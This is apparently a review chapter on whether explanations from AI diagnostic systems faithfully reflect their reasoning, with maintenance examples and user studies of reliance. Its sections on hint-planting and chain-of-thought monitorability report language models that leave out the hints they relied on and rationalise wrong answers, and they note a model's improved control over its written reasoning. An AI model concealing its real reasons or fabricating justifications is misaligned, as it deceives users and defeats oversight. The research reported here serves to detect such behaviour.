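The software has to replace each removed reading with something, and the choice of replacement can determine the test result. If it replaces vibration readings with zeros, the recording resembles one from a stopped pump. A classifier that associates zeros with "healthy" will then keep classifying a healthy pump as healthy, however many readings the software removes, so a correct explanation would fail the test. Baer and colleagues found that test results differed between classes in this way for two kinds of neural network on four public collections of time series. The differences were often largest with the most effective replacement methods.

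An average score can hide a difference between classes. If explanations score 1 for faulty pumps and 0 for healthy ones, the mean is 0.5. Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty of half the difference between the classes, which lowers the score to 0. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also treats the replacement method as a source of error and repeats its evaluation with a second method.

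An explanation can also pass a test of faithfulness even if it was produced without access to the model. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment that compared four attribution methods with maps of where people had looked in an image. The gaze maps were better at identifying the areas that mattered to a neural network, apparently because the network and the people relied on similar areas. Similarly, a report about knocks may happen to describe a classifier correctly, but it will still describe knocks if retraining makes the classifier rely on load instead.

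### Replacing the model with a random one

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a highlighted image changes when the network that produced it loses its training. They replaced the trained weights, the numbers that a network learns, with random ones, working back layer by layer from the output. They then compared the new highlighted images with the original.

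Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, stayed almost the same, as did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two. The outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. When they compared the new map with the old one ignoring sign, the two still correlated. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost at once, so the map no longer distinguished evidence for the bird from evidence against it.

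In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled data. These networks could only memorise the labels, and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which draws outlines without using a trained model, produced similar pictures.

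The same mistake is easy to make with vibration recordings, because short bursts stand out in them as edges do in a photograph. A method that highlighted every burst would look convincing to an engineer, regardless of what the classifier had learned.

However, whether a method passes depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. An engineer who wants to use a method on vibration signals should therefore repeat the test on them. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the trained network, and a poor explanation can also depend on it.

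Other ways of comparing methods do not show which is best. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three saliency map methods in a study with 166 participants. Guided Backpropagation did best on mathematical measures, Grad-CAM most improved participants' understanding of the classifier, and trust did not differ between the methods.

### Changing the cause that the explanation names

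An engineer can test a stated reason in the same way as a citation. If an assistant writes "I suspect the bearing because of the 94 knocks a second", the engineer can change the figure to 140 in a copy of the data and ask again. If the assistant repeats the diagnosis, the knocks may not have mattered, or they may have been one of two sufficient reasons, such as the knocks and a high bearing temperature. The engineer should therefore also change both readings together.

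*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested whether language models explain their own answers faithfully. One check asks the model which words were important to its answer, then removes them and repeats the question. Another asks the model to edit the text so that its answer should change, then tests whether it does. Faithfulness varied greatly with the model and the data set, so a good result with one assistant on one kind of text does not guarantee the same with another assistant or another kind of text.

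Language models can also give different answers to the same question, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives as a reason to distrust tests that use a single run. Suppose the assistant diagnoses a bearing fault in 18 of 20 runs with the original data. If it still does so in 17 of 20 runs after the change, the knocks probably had little influence. A fall to 3 of 20 would support the explanation. In either case, comparing one run before the change with one after could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

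*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong, leaving about two thirds uncorrected. This is good evidence that the explanations contain real information about the models.

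### Planting a hint

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A technician could easily read these steps as a record of how the assistant reached its diagnosis.

To test this, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. The AI company Anthropic used this design in 2025, following work by Turpin and colleagues from 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For a group of hints that included a claim of unauthorised access to the answer, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%.

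The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than the others, so brevity was not the reason for the omission. Training Claude to make more use of its reasoning on hard problems at first increased how often it mentioned the hint, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Anthropic then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often argued that the wrong answer was right. An equivalent in maintenance would be an assistant that takes the supervisor's guess from a work order and then writes a technical argument for it.

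*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was only 53.9% for hints in which the user expresses an opinion. A technician who says "I think it's the bearing" gives this type of hint, and the assistant's reasoning may then confirm the technician's theory with no sign that the theory influenced the answer.

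These percentages cover only cases in which the hint changed the answer. They also depend on who or what decides whether an explanation mentions the hint, so results can differ between experiments even when the models behave alike. Anthropic also notes that the questions were quizzes, easy enough that the models did not need to write out their reasoning. With a harder diagnosis, a model might be less able to leave out what it relied on.

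### Where matters stand with 2026 models

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about their models. They describe three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

| What happens | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
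| The model needs the written steps to reach its answer, but the words do not reflect the calculation | Change or remove steps and see whether performance falls as expected |
| The exact choice of words carries hidden information | Reword the steps without changing their meaning and see whether performance falls |

None of the three companies reports a full set of such tests. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's internal audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's documentation, however, suggests that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful than a previous-generation model's in some scenarios. Astra is also substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its chain of thought contains. A model would probably need this ability to conceal its reasoning deliberately, though having it does not make the reasoning unfaithful.

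A plant therefore cannot assume that a newer assistant gives more faithful explanations. It can run its own hint test by adding "supervisor suspects the bearing" to copies of old work orders. If the supplier displays only a summary of the chain of thought, the test applies only to the summary, because the full text may mention the hint even when the summary omits it.

### Must a usable explanation be unfaithful?

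The tests show that many explanations are unfaithful. A more general argument concludes that every explanation a technician can use must be:

1. Technicians need short explanations in terms of the equipment.
2. A model's computation is neither short nor in those terms.
3. A usable explanation must therefore alter the computation.
4. An explanation that alters the computation is unfaithful.

The claim that technicians want short explanations is largely right while they are at the machine, where they won't want to read 200,000 attribution scores. But a technician who disagrees with a diagnosis may have good reason to read further, and an engineer who reviews the case the next day has more time. A short explanation on the first screen can also lead to a longer one, so keeping it brief does not limit how much the software can explain.

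The claim about computation is false for some systems. A mechanic using DELTA, the locomotive repair aid, could read the rule the program had used. The claim is true of a neural network's individual multiplications, but a long calculation can have a short, accurate description. A pocket calculator contains thousands of transistors, and "it adds the two numbers" correctly describes what they do.

Engineers have to find out whether a particular network has such a description. "It responds to vibration that repeats 94 times a second" may be accurate for one network, while another may combine hundreds of weak signs, none of which a technician would recognise. For the second network the conflict is real, and a simple sentence about knocks would be false.

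The step from alteration to unfaithfulness is the weakest. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it will deviate from the model's reasoning for some inputs. They conclude that perfect faithfulness will probably never exist and that researchers should measure degrees of it instead. But an explanation can lose information without stating anything false, just as a street map can omit trees without leading drivers to think there are none.

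Omission becomes misstatement when the reader will draw a false conclusion from what remains. Suppose the screen reads "The classifier relied mainly on vibration near 94 Hz", and the full score is 0.70. An engineer can remove all the other inputs and run the classifier again:

- **The score is 0.66.** The omitted inputs added little, and "mainly" is accurate.
- **The score is 0.32.** The omitted inputs accounted for much of the diagnosis, so the sentence is misleading although it names a real influence.

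Even a small influence can matter when the score is near the alarm threshold. If the alarm sounds at 0.65 and the housing temperature contributed 0.06 to a score just above that, the alarm would not have sounded without it. A technician who knows the temperature sensor is unreliable would want to be told this. Technicians would also want to know about any input that counted against the diagnosis, because leaving it out makes all the evidence seem to point to the bearing.

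Researchers disagree about whether reasoning that leaves out a hint is unfaithful. Anthropic treats it as unfaithful, while *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it can be faithful. It is sensible to judge the omission by what the text is presented as. If an assistant lists checks for the technician to make, it can leave out the supervisor's guess without misleading anybody. If it lists the reasons for its diagnosis and the guess changed that diagnosis, the list is misleading. Inventing an argument for the supervisor's theory is more misleading, because it adds a false reason to the omission.

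Translating an explanation into equipment terms carries a different risk, which is that a claim about the classifier can get mixed with a claim about the pump. "The classifier detected outer-race knocks" implies both that the classifier responded to vibration near 94 Hz and that an outer-race defect in this pump produces knocks at that rate. The second claim would be false if the pump had the nine-ball bearing. Putting the two claims in separate sentences keeps the explanation short and lets the technician check the second one by confirming the number of balls.

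The argument therefore does not show that usable explanations must be unfaithful. Some models still have no short, accurate description, and researchers have proposed three ways of dealing with this practical problem.

### Use models that people can follow

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that engineers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In Jacovi and Goldberg's summary, she holds that interpretable models offer more faithful explanations by design.

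The case for using rules that people can read is strong in maintenance. If a program reports a defect whenever the knocks at the outer-race rate exceed a limit, that rule explains the diagnosis exactly because the program used it to make the diagnosis. An explanation added to an opaque classifier will misdescribe some diagnoses, and the technician cannot tell which. An engineer who reads the rules before installation can also find and delete a faulty one, such as "motor current above 18 amps", which prevents missed faults as well as false alarms. A technician sees an explanation only after an alarm, so it cannot reveal a fault the program missed.

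Interpretable methods are not always less accurate. In the tests by Decker and colleagues described earlier, a simple check of the envelope spectrum found more of the real bearing damage at a new speed than any neural network did, but a far larger share of its alarms were false.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody tests it. Researchers once regarded attention weights as inherently interpretable, for example, but now dispute whether they are faithful. Designers who make this claim for a model can test its explanations like any others. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) does so for a classifier that describes each stretch of a signal by learned patterns. It replaces the highest-ranked stretches according to three different rules and compares the results with those for random and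 reversed rankings.

An interpretable model can also be too large to understand, since a technician can follow one rule but not the interaction of several thousand. Such models suit some tasks better than others. Engineers can set a limit for bearing knocks, but nobody has an equally transparent program that can read a work order in ordinary language and relate it to a manual.

### Test explanations that software adds afterwards

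A plant may already have an opaque classifier that finds more faults than any rule its engineers can write. Giving it up for clearer explanations would mean more breakdowns. The engineers can instead keep the classifier, add explanations and measure how often they are wrong, as they would with any other instrument. Jacovi and Goldberg's call for degrees of faithfulness supports this, because an explanation method may be reliable for outer-race defects at normal load but unreliable during start-up. Engineers who know this can use the method only where it is reliable.

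*LiteInception* (2026), which presents a system for diagnosing faults in light aircraft, tests the system's explanations in two ways. For each fault, the researchers applied four attribution methods to 30 correctly classified samples and trusted only the sensors that all four ranked in the top five. They also added noise to the readings and checked whether the attributions changed as the classifier became less confident.

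These checks are better than none, but they have gaps. Four methods can agree because they share a weakness. Using only correctly classified samples leaves out the wrong diagnoses, where a technician most needs to know what happened. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a faithfulness test should work equally well on incorrect outputs. The noise check is also ambiguous. *LiteInception* treats an attribution that never changes as a possible sign of bias in the data, but an accurate attribution should also stay the same if the classifier keeps relying on the same sensor.

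A method that is faithful on average may still give an unfaithful explanation for a particular alarm. Software can test each explanation before displaying it by removing a few inputs, which takes only a few more runs of the classifier. If removing the supposedly decisive reading barely changes the score, the screen can show "no reliable explanation available". Technicians would then see fewer explanations but have more reason to believe them.

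### Give technicians evidence about the machine

A technician wants to know whether the outer race has a pit. Knocks at 94 per second are evidence of a pit regardless of how the classifier reached its diagnosis, and so is roughness felt when turning the shaft by hand. On this view, the software should use its diagnosis only to decide what to look for, then present observations the technician can verify.

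This avoids the dispute about computation. If the motor-load classifier diagnoses a bearing defect in a healthy pump, the technician looks for the knocks, finds none and rejects the diagnosis. If the race is pitted, the technician finds the knocks and replaces the bearing. Both decisions are right, and nobody needs to know that the classifier relied on the load. Müller and colleagues similarly point out that measuring an attribution's fidelity shows whether the highlighted areas mattered to the network, but not whether they mean anything to the person who has to decide. DENet's comparison with the bearing formula fits this approach well.

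One objection is that software looking for evidence to support a diagnosis will usually find some. A worn pump has many small irregularities, and a program that lists three of them can make almost any diagnosis look well founded. The remedy is to choose the checks for each fault in advance and report all the results, including any expected signs, such as knocking, that were not found.

A harder objection to answer is that evidence about the machine helps only after an alarm. When a pump with a pitted bearing race runs at half load, the motor-load classifier classifies the pump as healthy, so the technician has nothing to check. The engineers who maintain the classifier therefore need faithful explanations even if the technicians can do without them.

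### When the technician cannot check

The case for evidence about the machine also assumes that somebody can examine the machine. This fails in several situations:

- **The check costs too much.** Opening a large gearbox may take a crane and two days of lost production. If replacing the suspected gear adds only a few hours, checking first saves very little.
- **The check is dangerous.** A technician may have to stand beside a running pump whose bearing could seize.
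- **The check is impossible.** The pump may be on the seabed, or the fault may come and go. A forecast, such as Samsara's 22% risk of a more serious fault, describes something that has not happened yet.

The technician then has to rely on the system, so it matters what the diagnosis was based on. Suppose a classifier has raised 50 alarms on seabed pumps, and later inspections confirmed 45. It now reports an outer-race defect in a pump that received a new bearing last month. Judging by that record, the alarm has a 90% chance of being right, and lifting the pump would cost far more than the bearing.

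A faithful explanation that names the motor current lets the operator see that the alarm may not indicate a worn bearing. The earlier pumps were old and ran at full load, so most of them would have had worn bearings anyway. This pump also runs at full load, so the classifier would have raised the alarm whatever the condition of its bearing. A plausible report about bearing wear would have hidden this, and the operator might have paid for a ship to retrieve a healthy pump.

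A faithful explanation that cites knocks at the right rate would strengthen the case for lifting the pump, though it could not rule out another source of the knocks. The operator can also test the diagnosis without lifting the pump, by reducing the load for an hour. If the diagnosis disappears, the classifier was probably responding to the motor current, because a pitted race stays pitted when the load drops. The knocks may also weaken at lower load, however, so the operator should check the vibration recording as well as the diagnosis.

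## How explanations change the decisions of inspectors and technicians

A technician can ignore a faithful explanation, misread it or rely on it too much. Researchers study this by giving people the same diagnoses with and without explanations and comparing their decisions.

### Trust can rise while accuracy falls

These experiments measure four things that are easy to confuse. Satisfaction is how much people like the software, as in the user ratings of the Solution Investigator Agent described earlier. Trust is a person's belief that the system will help them achieve their goals. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measures it by asking people for a score from 0 to 10. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right, and speed is how long each decision takes.

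Reliance is what people do with the system's advice. It is appropriate when they follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

Suppose technicians have to decide whether each of 100 pumps needs a new bearing, and the classifier's advice is right for 80 of them. An invented experiment could produce these results:

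| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust score (0–10) | 6 | 8 |
| Average time per decision | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Correct advice followed | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong advice overruled | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 86 of 100 | 83 of 100 |

With explanations, the technicians trust the classifier more, work faster and reject less of its correct advice. But they also follow 15 pieces of wrong advice instead of 6, so they make three more mistakes overall, which a study measuring only trust and speed would have missed.

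The effect on accuracy depends on how often the advice is right:

Accuracy = *a* × (1 − *U*) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *O*)

Here *a* is the share of advice that is correct, *U* is the rate of under-reliance and *O* is the rate of over-reliance. In the table, explanations lower *U* from 10% to 2.5% and raise *O* from 30% to 75%. If the classifier were right for 95 pumps and the technicians behaved in the same way, explanations would raise their accuracy from 89% to 94%. Explanations would lower their accuracy if the classifier were right less than about 86% of the time.

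The formula fits a yes-or-no decision, where anyone who rejects wrong advice makes the right choice. A technician who correctly rejects a diagnosis of a bearing defect may still choose wrongly between misalignment and cavitation.

### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested explanations on people doing their usual kind of work. At a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, 48 workers inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. The workers had an average of 13.8 years of experience, and each had 35 minutes to inspect the whole set.

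Every worker saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from an AI system. The score ran from 0 to 100, and anything below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, which coloured the places where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

| Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
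| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI results followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI results overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Time per board | 5.01 seconds | 4.88 seconds | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards that a worker approves and the share of defective boards that the worker rejects, so a worker cannot score well by approving everything.

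The AI's own figures imply that it was wrong about roughly 5 of the 200 boards. Workers who had only the score therefore rejected a correct result on about 13 boards each and accepted a wrong result on fewer than one. Workers with the heatmap rejected a correct result on about 3. Nearly all of the improvement came from reducing under-reliance, the rejection of correct results.

A worker who always followed the AI's score would have reached 95.6%, almost the same as the average with heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues had told the workers that the AI could make mistakes, but not how rarely it made them. Telling them its accuracy might have produced part of the gain, but the experiment had no group that tested this. The heatmap also seems to have helped workers catch the AI's errors, but that result is less certain because there were only about five errors per worker.

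In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed more of the AI's correct results (82.1%, compared with 72.4% without heatmaps) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8%, compared with 57.7%).

The AI made only about five errors in this set too, so the change in over-reliance could be due to chance. If the change is real, the radiologists, like the technicians in the invented example, became less likely to reject correct advice and more likely to accept wrong advice. Their decisions still improved overall because the AI was right about 90% of the time. At these rates of reliance, heatmaps would increase the number of right decisions as long as the AI was right more than about 42% of the time. That calculation unrealistically treats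 a missed lesion and a false alarm as equally serious.

### Chocolate bars and misplaced highlights

Software can also reach the right result but highlight the wrong place. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) studied this with photographs of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars. In each of two experiments, 30 volunteers from a university participant pool had five seconds per photograph to decide whether one of the bars was faulty.

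Before each photograph, participants saw a message about whether the AI had found a fault. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the suspected bar. There was no real AI. The researchers wrote the messages and placed the boxes themselves so they could control every kind of error.

The second experiment used only fractures, which were the hardest faults to see:

| Situation | Share of photographs | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
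|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present, box on the fault | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault present, box on a sound bar | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault present, AI reports none | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, AI reports none | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| No fault, box on a sound bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Across all the photographs, the boxes cut the average time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, even though 30% of the simulated outputs were wrong in some way.

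The second row shows how boxes misled participants in photographs where the AI correctly reported a fault but marked the wrong bar. Eye tracking showed that with boxes, participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6, and looked at the real fault in 54% of these photographs instead of 75%.

Müller and colleagues had predicted that people would check the marked bar, see that it was sound and conclude that the whole mould was sound. The eye movements fit this account. Participants tested the reason the AI gave, correctly found it to be false, and then rejected a correct result. This under-reliance on the AI's message came from relying too much on the box.

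The same thing could happen at the pump. Suppose the classifier correctly reports a damaged bearing and the screen highlights the drive-end bearing, but the damage is at the other end. A technician who opens the drive end and finds a smooth track could reasonably record the diagnosis as a false alarm.

Boxes on the fault prevented about 31 errors per 100 faulty moulds, and misplaced boxes caused about 25. Both kinds of error let a faulty bar through, so the two figures are comparable. At these rates, boxes on faulty moulds would do more harm than good if more than about 55% of them were misplaced. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably stop relying on the boxes well before that point.

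The first experiment showed the same pattern with smaller effects. It included faults that were easy to spot, such as air bubbles and nuts. Errors fell from 19.3% to 5.0% when the box was on the fault and rose from 17.2% to 27.4% when it was misplaced.

### Why the inspection results differ

Both studies found that highlighting reduced errors overall. They reach different conclusions partly because Müller and colleagues planted enough misplaced boxes to measure their effect separately, while the Siemens system rarely made mistakes of any kind. The designs also differ in other ways:

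| | Circuit boards | Chocolate, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Experienced factory workers | University volunteers |
| System | A working AI, wrong on about 2.5% of boards | Simulated, 30% of outputs wrong |
| Explanation | Heatmap of differences from a faultless board | Red box |
| Aid for checking | Photograph of a faultless board | None |
| Time | About 10 seconds per board | At most 5 seconds per photograph |
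| Comparison | Different people with and without heatmaps | The same people with and without boxes |
| Speed | No significant change | Faster with boxes |

The reference photograph may be the most important difference between the two experiments. A Siemens worker could compare a highlighted spot with the same spot on the photograph and see at once whether a component was missing. The radiologists had no comparable way to check whether a shadow on an X-ray was a lesion, and they overruled far fewer of the AI's errors. However, neither experiment varied the reference photograph, so the other differences could also explain this gap.

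A larger body of research partly supports this explanation. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for image classifiers. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often had no effect or made it worse. They also frequently raised people's reported trust in the AI without improving how well people and the AI performed together.

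The effect of saliency maps depended on the task. In studies where people had to assess the AI, for example by predicting its next answer or detecting a bias, the maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong. In studies where people had to assess the image itself, as inspectors do, benefits were less common and usually appeared only when the AI was right. The choice of saliency method had little influence. The later journal version, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), stresses that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the outcomes.

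Saliency maps tend to help inspectors least when the AI has made a mistake, perhaps partly because they show where the AI found its evidence but not how it interpreted that evidence. Müller cites an earlier review by Fok and Weld, who suggested that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. A highlighted gap on a circuit board meets that condition because the worker can see that the part is missing.

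The review has limits that matter for maintenance. It excluded graphs and time series, so it offers no evidence about highlighted vibration recordings. It also excluded studies with simulated AI, like the experiment with chocolate. It set no minimum standard for study quality.

### A fault tree against a list of probabilities

Finding a fault in a machine takes more steps than judging a photograph. *Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024) describes a test that the researchers built because they found no earlier publication on how technicians interact with diagnostic systems during repairs.

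The participants had to find and replace faulty parts in a nine-part circuit that imitated the door sensor of a computer-controlled machine tool. They used a multimeter and one of two diagnostic aids. Fifteen followed a fault tree through the possible causes in a fixed order, and another 15 used a system that gave the probability that each part was faulty.

| Measure | Fault tree | Probabilities |
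|---|---|---|
| Average time | 477 seconds | 563 seconds |
| Parts checked | 8.20 | 8.07 |
| Good parts replaced by mistake, whole group | 3 | 7 |
| Workload rating | 6.44 | 8.56 |

The fault-tree group was 15% faster, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The other differences were not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence against diagnostic AI, because the "AI" made no diagnosis. The researchers assigned its probabilities at random and arranged the task so that a participant who followed either aid would check eight parts. A real system could save time by naming the most likely fault first, but this design removed that advantage and so compared only the two screens. Each check took about 58 seconds with the fault tree and 70 seconds with the probabilities, and the researchers attribute the difference mainly to the interface. They estimate that showing only two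 options would save 8.4 seconds and reduce mental load by 15%.

Despite the paper's title, the participants were college students with no relevant experience. A technician who already knows which wire usually breaks might work more slowly with a fixed sequence of checks than with a list of probabilities.

### Explanations for a hydraulic system

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G. (2021) tested the explanations themselves in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*. They asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor malfunction or had failed. Software proposed an answer each time and was wrong in 8 of 48 cases. In four of those, it used a reading that the company's procedure did not allow, and in the other four it gave too much weight to an unreliable reading.

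Each student worked with four versions of the screen. One gave no reasons, one showed how much weight the software gave each reading, one showed its if-then rules, and one showed both. The researchers found no significant effect on accuracy, reliance, trust, workload or speed.

The study could have missed an effect of the explanations, because each student saw only two wrong answers with each version of the screen. For the version with weights, the published figures are compatible with anything from a 40% fall in the odds of rejecting a wrong answer to a threefold rise. The odds of a right answer overall were about 1.5 times as high with the weights as without them, a difference close to statistical significance.

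The task may also have limited the effect an explanation could have. The researchers had trained the students to work out the answer from the readings and limits on the screen, so a student who followed this procedure could find the right answer without looking at the software's reasons. Technicians at a real machine often lack such a procedure, so an explanation could help them more, or mislead them more easily.

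### What maintenance experts at mines said

In *Development and usability evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS prototype*, Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin (2024) tested a prototype computerised maintenance management system (CMMS), which stores work orders and schedules. The prototype also predicted when underground vehicles would need servicing. Nine maintenance experts from five mines in eastern Canada tried it and then answered questionnaires.

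The experts said they would be willing to rely on the predictions if the software explained them suitably. They preferred graphs that showed the full range of the data. This is useful evidence of what experts want, but the questionnaire measured only their intention to rely on the system, and people don't always act on such intentions. The study also didn't test whether the explanations helped the experts distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

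### Does experience protect against bad advice?

Senoner and colleagues found that heatmaps helped factory workers only slightly more than untrained people. In the circuit-board test, heatmaps improved the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 6.3 when the researchers repeated the test with untrained people recruited online. Comparing a highlighted spot with a reference photograph takes little knowledge of electronics. Expertise could matter more for a task such as reading a vibration spectrum, where technicians may need more knowledge to judge the explanation.

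Older research suggests that visual cues may even make experts perform worse. Müller and colleagues describe a study of mammograms in which marking suspicious areas helped weaker readers but hurt the best ones. In airport luggage screening, cues helped most when the screeners had little experience or the objects were hard to recognise. Skilled readers benefit less from a cue, and it can harm their performance more if it leads them to end a thorough search early.

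The most effective cues can also cause the most harm. In another study that Müller and colleagues describe, a full circle around part of a medical image helped people find tumours inside the circle more than a dashed one did, but it also made them worse at finding tumours outside it.

The radiologists had worked in the field for 13.5 years on average but still accepted over 40% of the AI's errors, with or without a heatmap. The chocolate inspectors were all beginners, yet they differed widely in how long they kept searching after finding an empty box. A technician's years in the job may therefore be a poor guide to how they will react to a misplaced highlight.

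### Displayed confidence and earlier experience

A confidence level should help people decide when to follow the system. For example, a technician could accept a diagnosis at 95% and check one at 55% more carefully. Experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason show that people's general trust in the system also affects their decisions, even when each piece of advice comes with a confidence level.

The participants were medical doctors, recruited online, who diagnosed 30 patients from written lists of symptoms. For each patient, a doctor first chose one of four conditions, then saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, and could change the answer. The doctor then learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. The AI was simulated, and its confidence was calibrated by design. The AI was right about 71% of the time, and the doctors on their own were right 74% of the time.

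The doctors switched to the AI's diagnosis in 26% of the cases where it was wrong when their trust was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases where the doctor had at first disagreed with the AI, so they are not comparable with the radiologists' rates.

The doctors reported their own trust rather than being assigned it at random, so the figures do not prove that trust caused the errors. A doctor who felt unsure about medicine in general might both trust the AI more and switch more often. But the researchers also tried changing the advice according to the doctor's trust. When trust was low, the software added reasons for its diagnosis, and when trust was high, it added reasons why the diagnosis might be wrong. For the pump, such a reason could be "The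 knocks may come from the pump next to this one."

Across their experiments with doctors and with lay people answering science questions, these additions reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. A forced pause before the final decision reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance, as it gave people time to doubt the AI without giving them a new reason to believe it.

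Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate a user's trust accurately enough from behaviour alone, so the software had to ask for a rating after every case. In maintenance, trust can also drift further from the system's real accuracy because feedback is slower. The doctors learned the right answer within seconds, but a technician may wait weeks to find out whether a repair worked, or may never find out what was wrong with the old bearing.

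Other evidence also suggests that showing uncertainty can help. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites two laboratory studies of language models, one in which signs of uncertainty reduced over-reliance and one in which highlighting by confidence helped users catch errors. It also cites an experiment in which marking uncertain words reduced over-reliance but often slowed users down and did not reliably lead them to rely on the model appropriately. Some of those users presumably rejected correct answers as well as wrong ones.

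### Sources that lower trust but not reliance

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested a detailed form of source citation with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. The participants edited texts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They improved a summary of the papers in one task and defended one of the papers against likely criticism in the other.

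Each participant used two interfaces. The ordinary one linked sentences in the assistant's answers to the matching passages in the papers. The other, PaperTrail, split the answers and the papers into claims and showed which of the answers' claims the papers supported, which they did not, and which points from the papers the answers left out.

The researchers measured reliance by how much of the original text the participants kept:

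Reliance = 1 − (smallest number of word changes needed / number of words in the longer version)

A change means adding, deleting or replacing a word, not counting common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the participant made no such changes.

| Measure | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
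| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants' trust in the language model fell significantly with PaperTrail, as did usability, but their reliance and confidence did not change significantly. They still kept about three quarters of the model's text.

Time pressure is one likely reason. The researchers had asked participants to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and more than half mentioned the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The assistant was also slow to respond, and some participants found the interface cluttered. A technician whose production line has stopped may react the same way to a screen full of evidence.

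The measure of reliance counts edits regardless of whether they were needed. A participant who carefully checked a sentence and found it correct would leave it unedited, as would one who accepted it without thought. The result therefore shows that participants edited about as much as before, but not that they failed to check the text or let errors through.

Both interfaces also showed sources, so the experiment did not test an assistant that shows none. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a relevant 2025 experiment by Kim and co-authors, which is separate from the chemical-plant test described earlier. In that experiment, explanations tended to make people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on correct ones.

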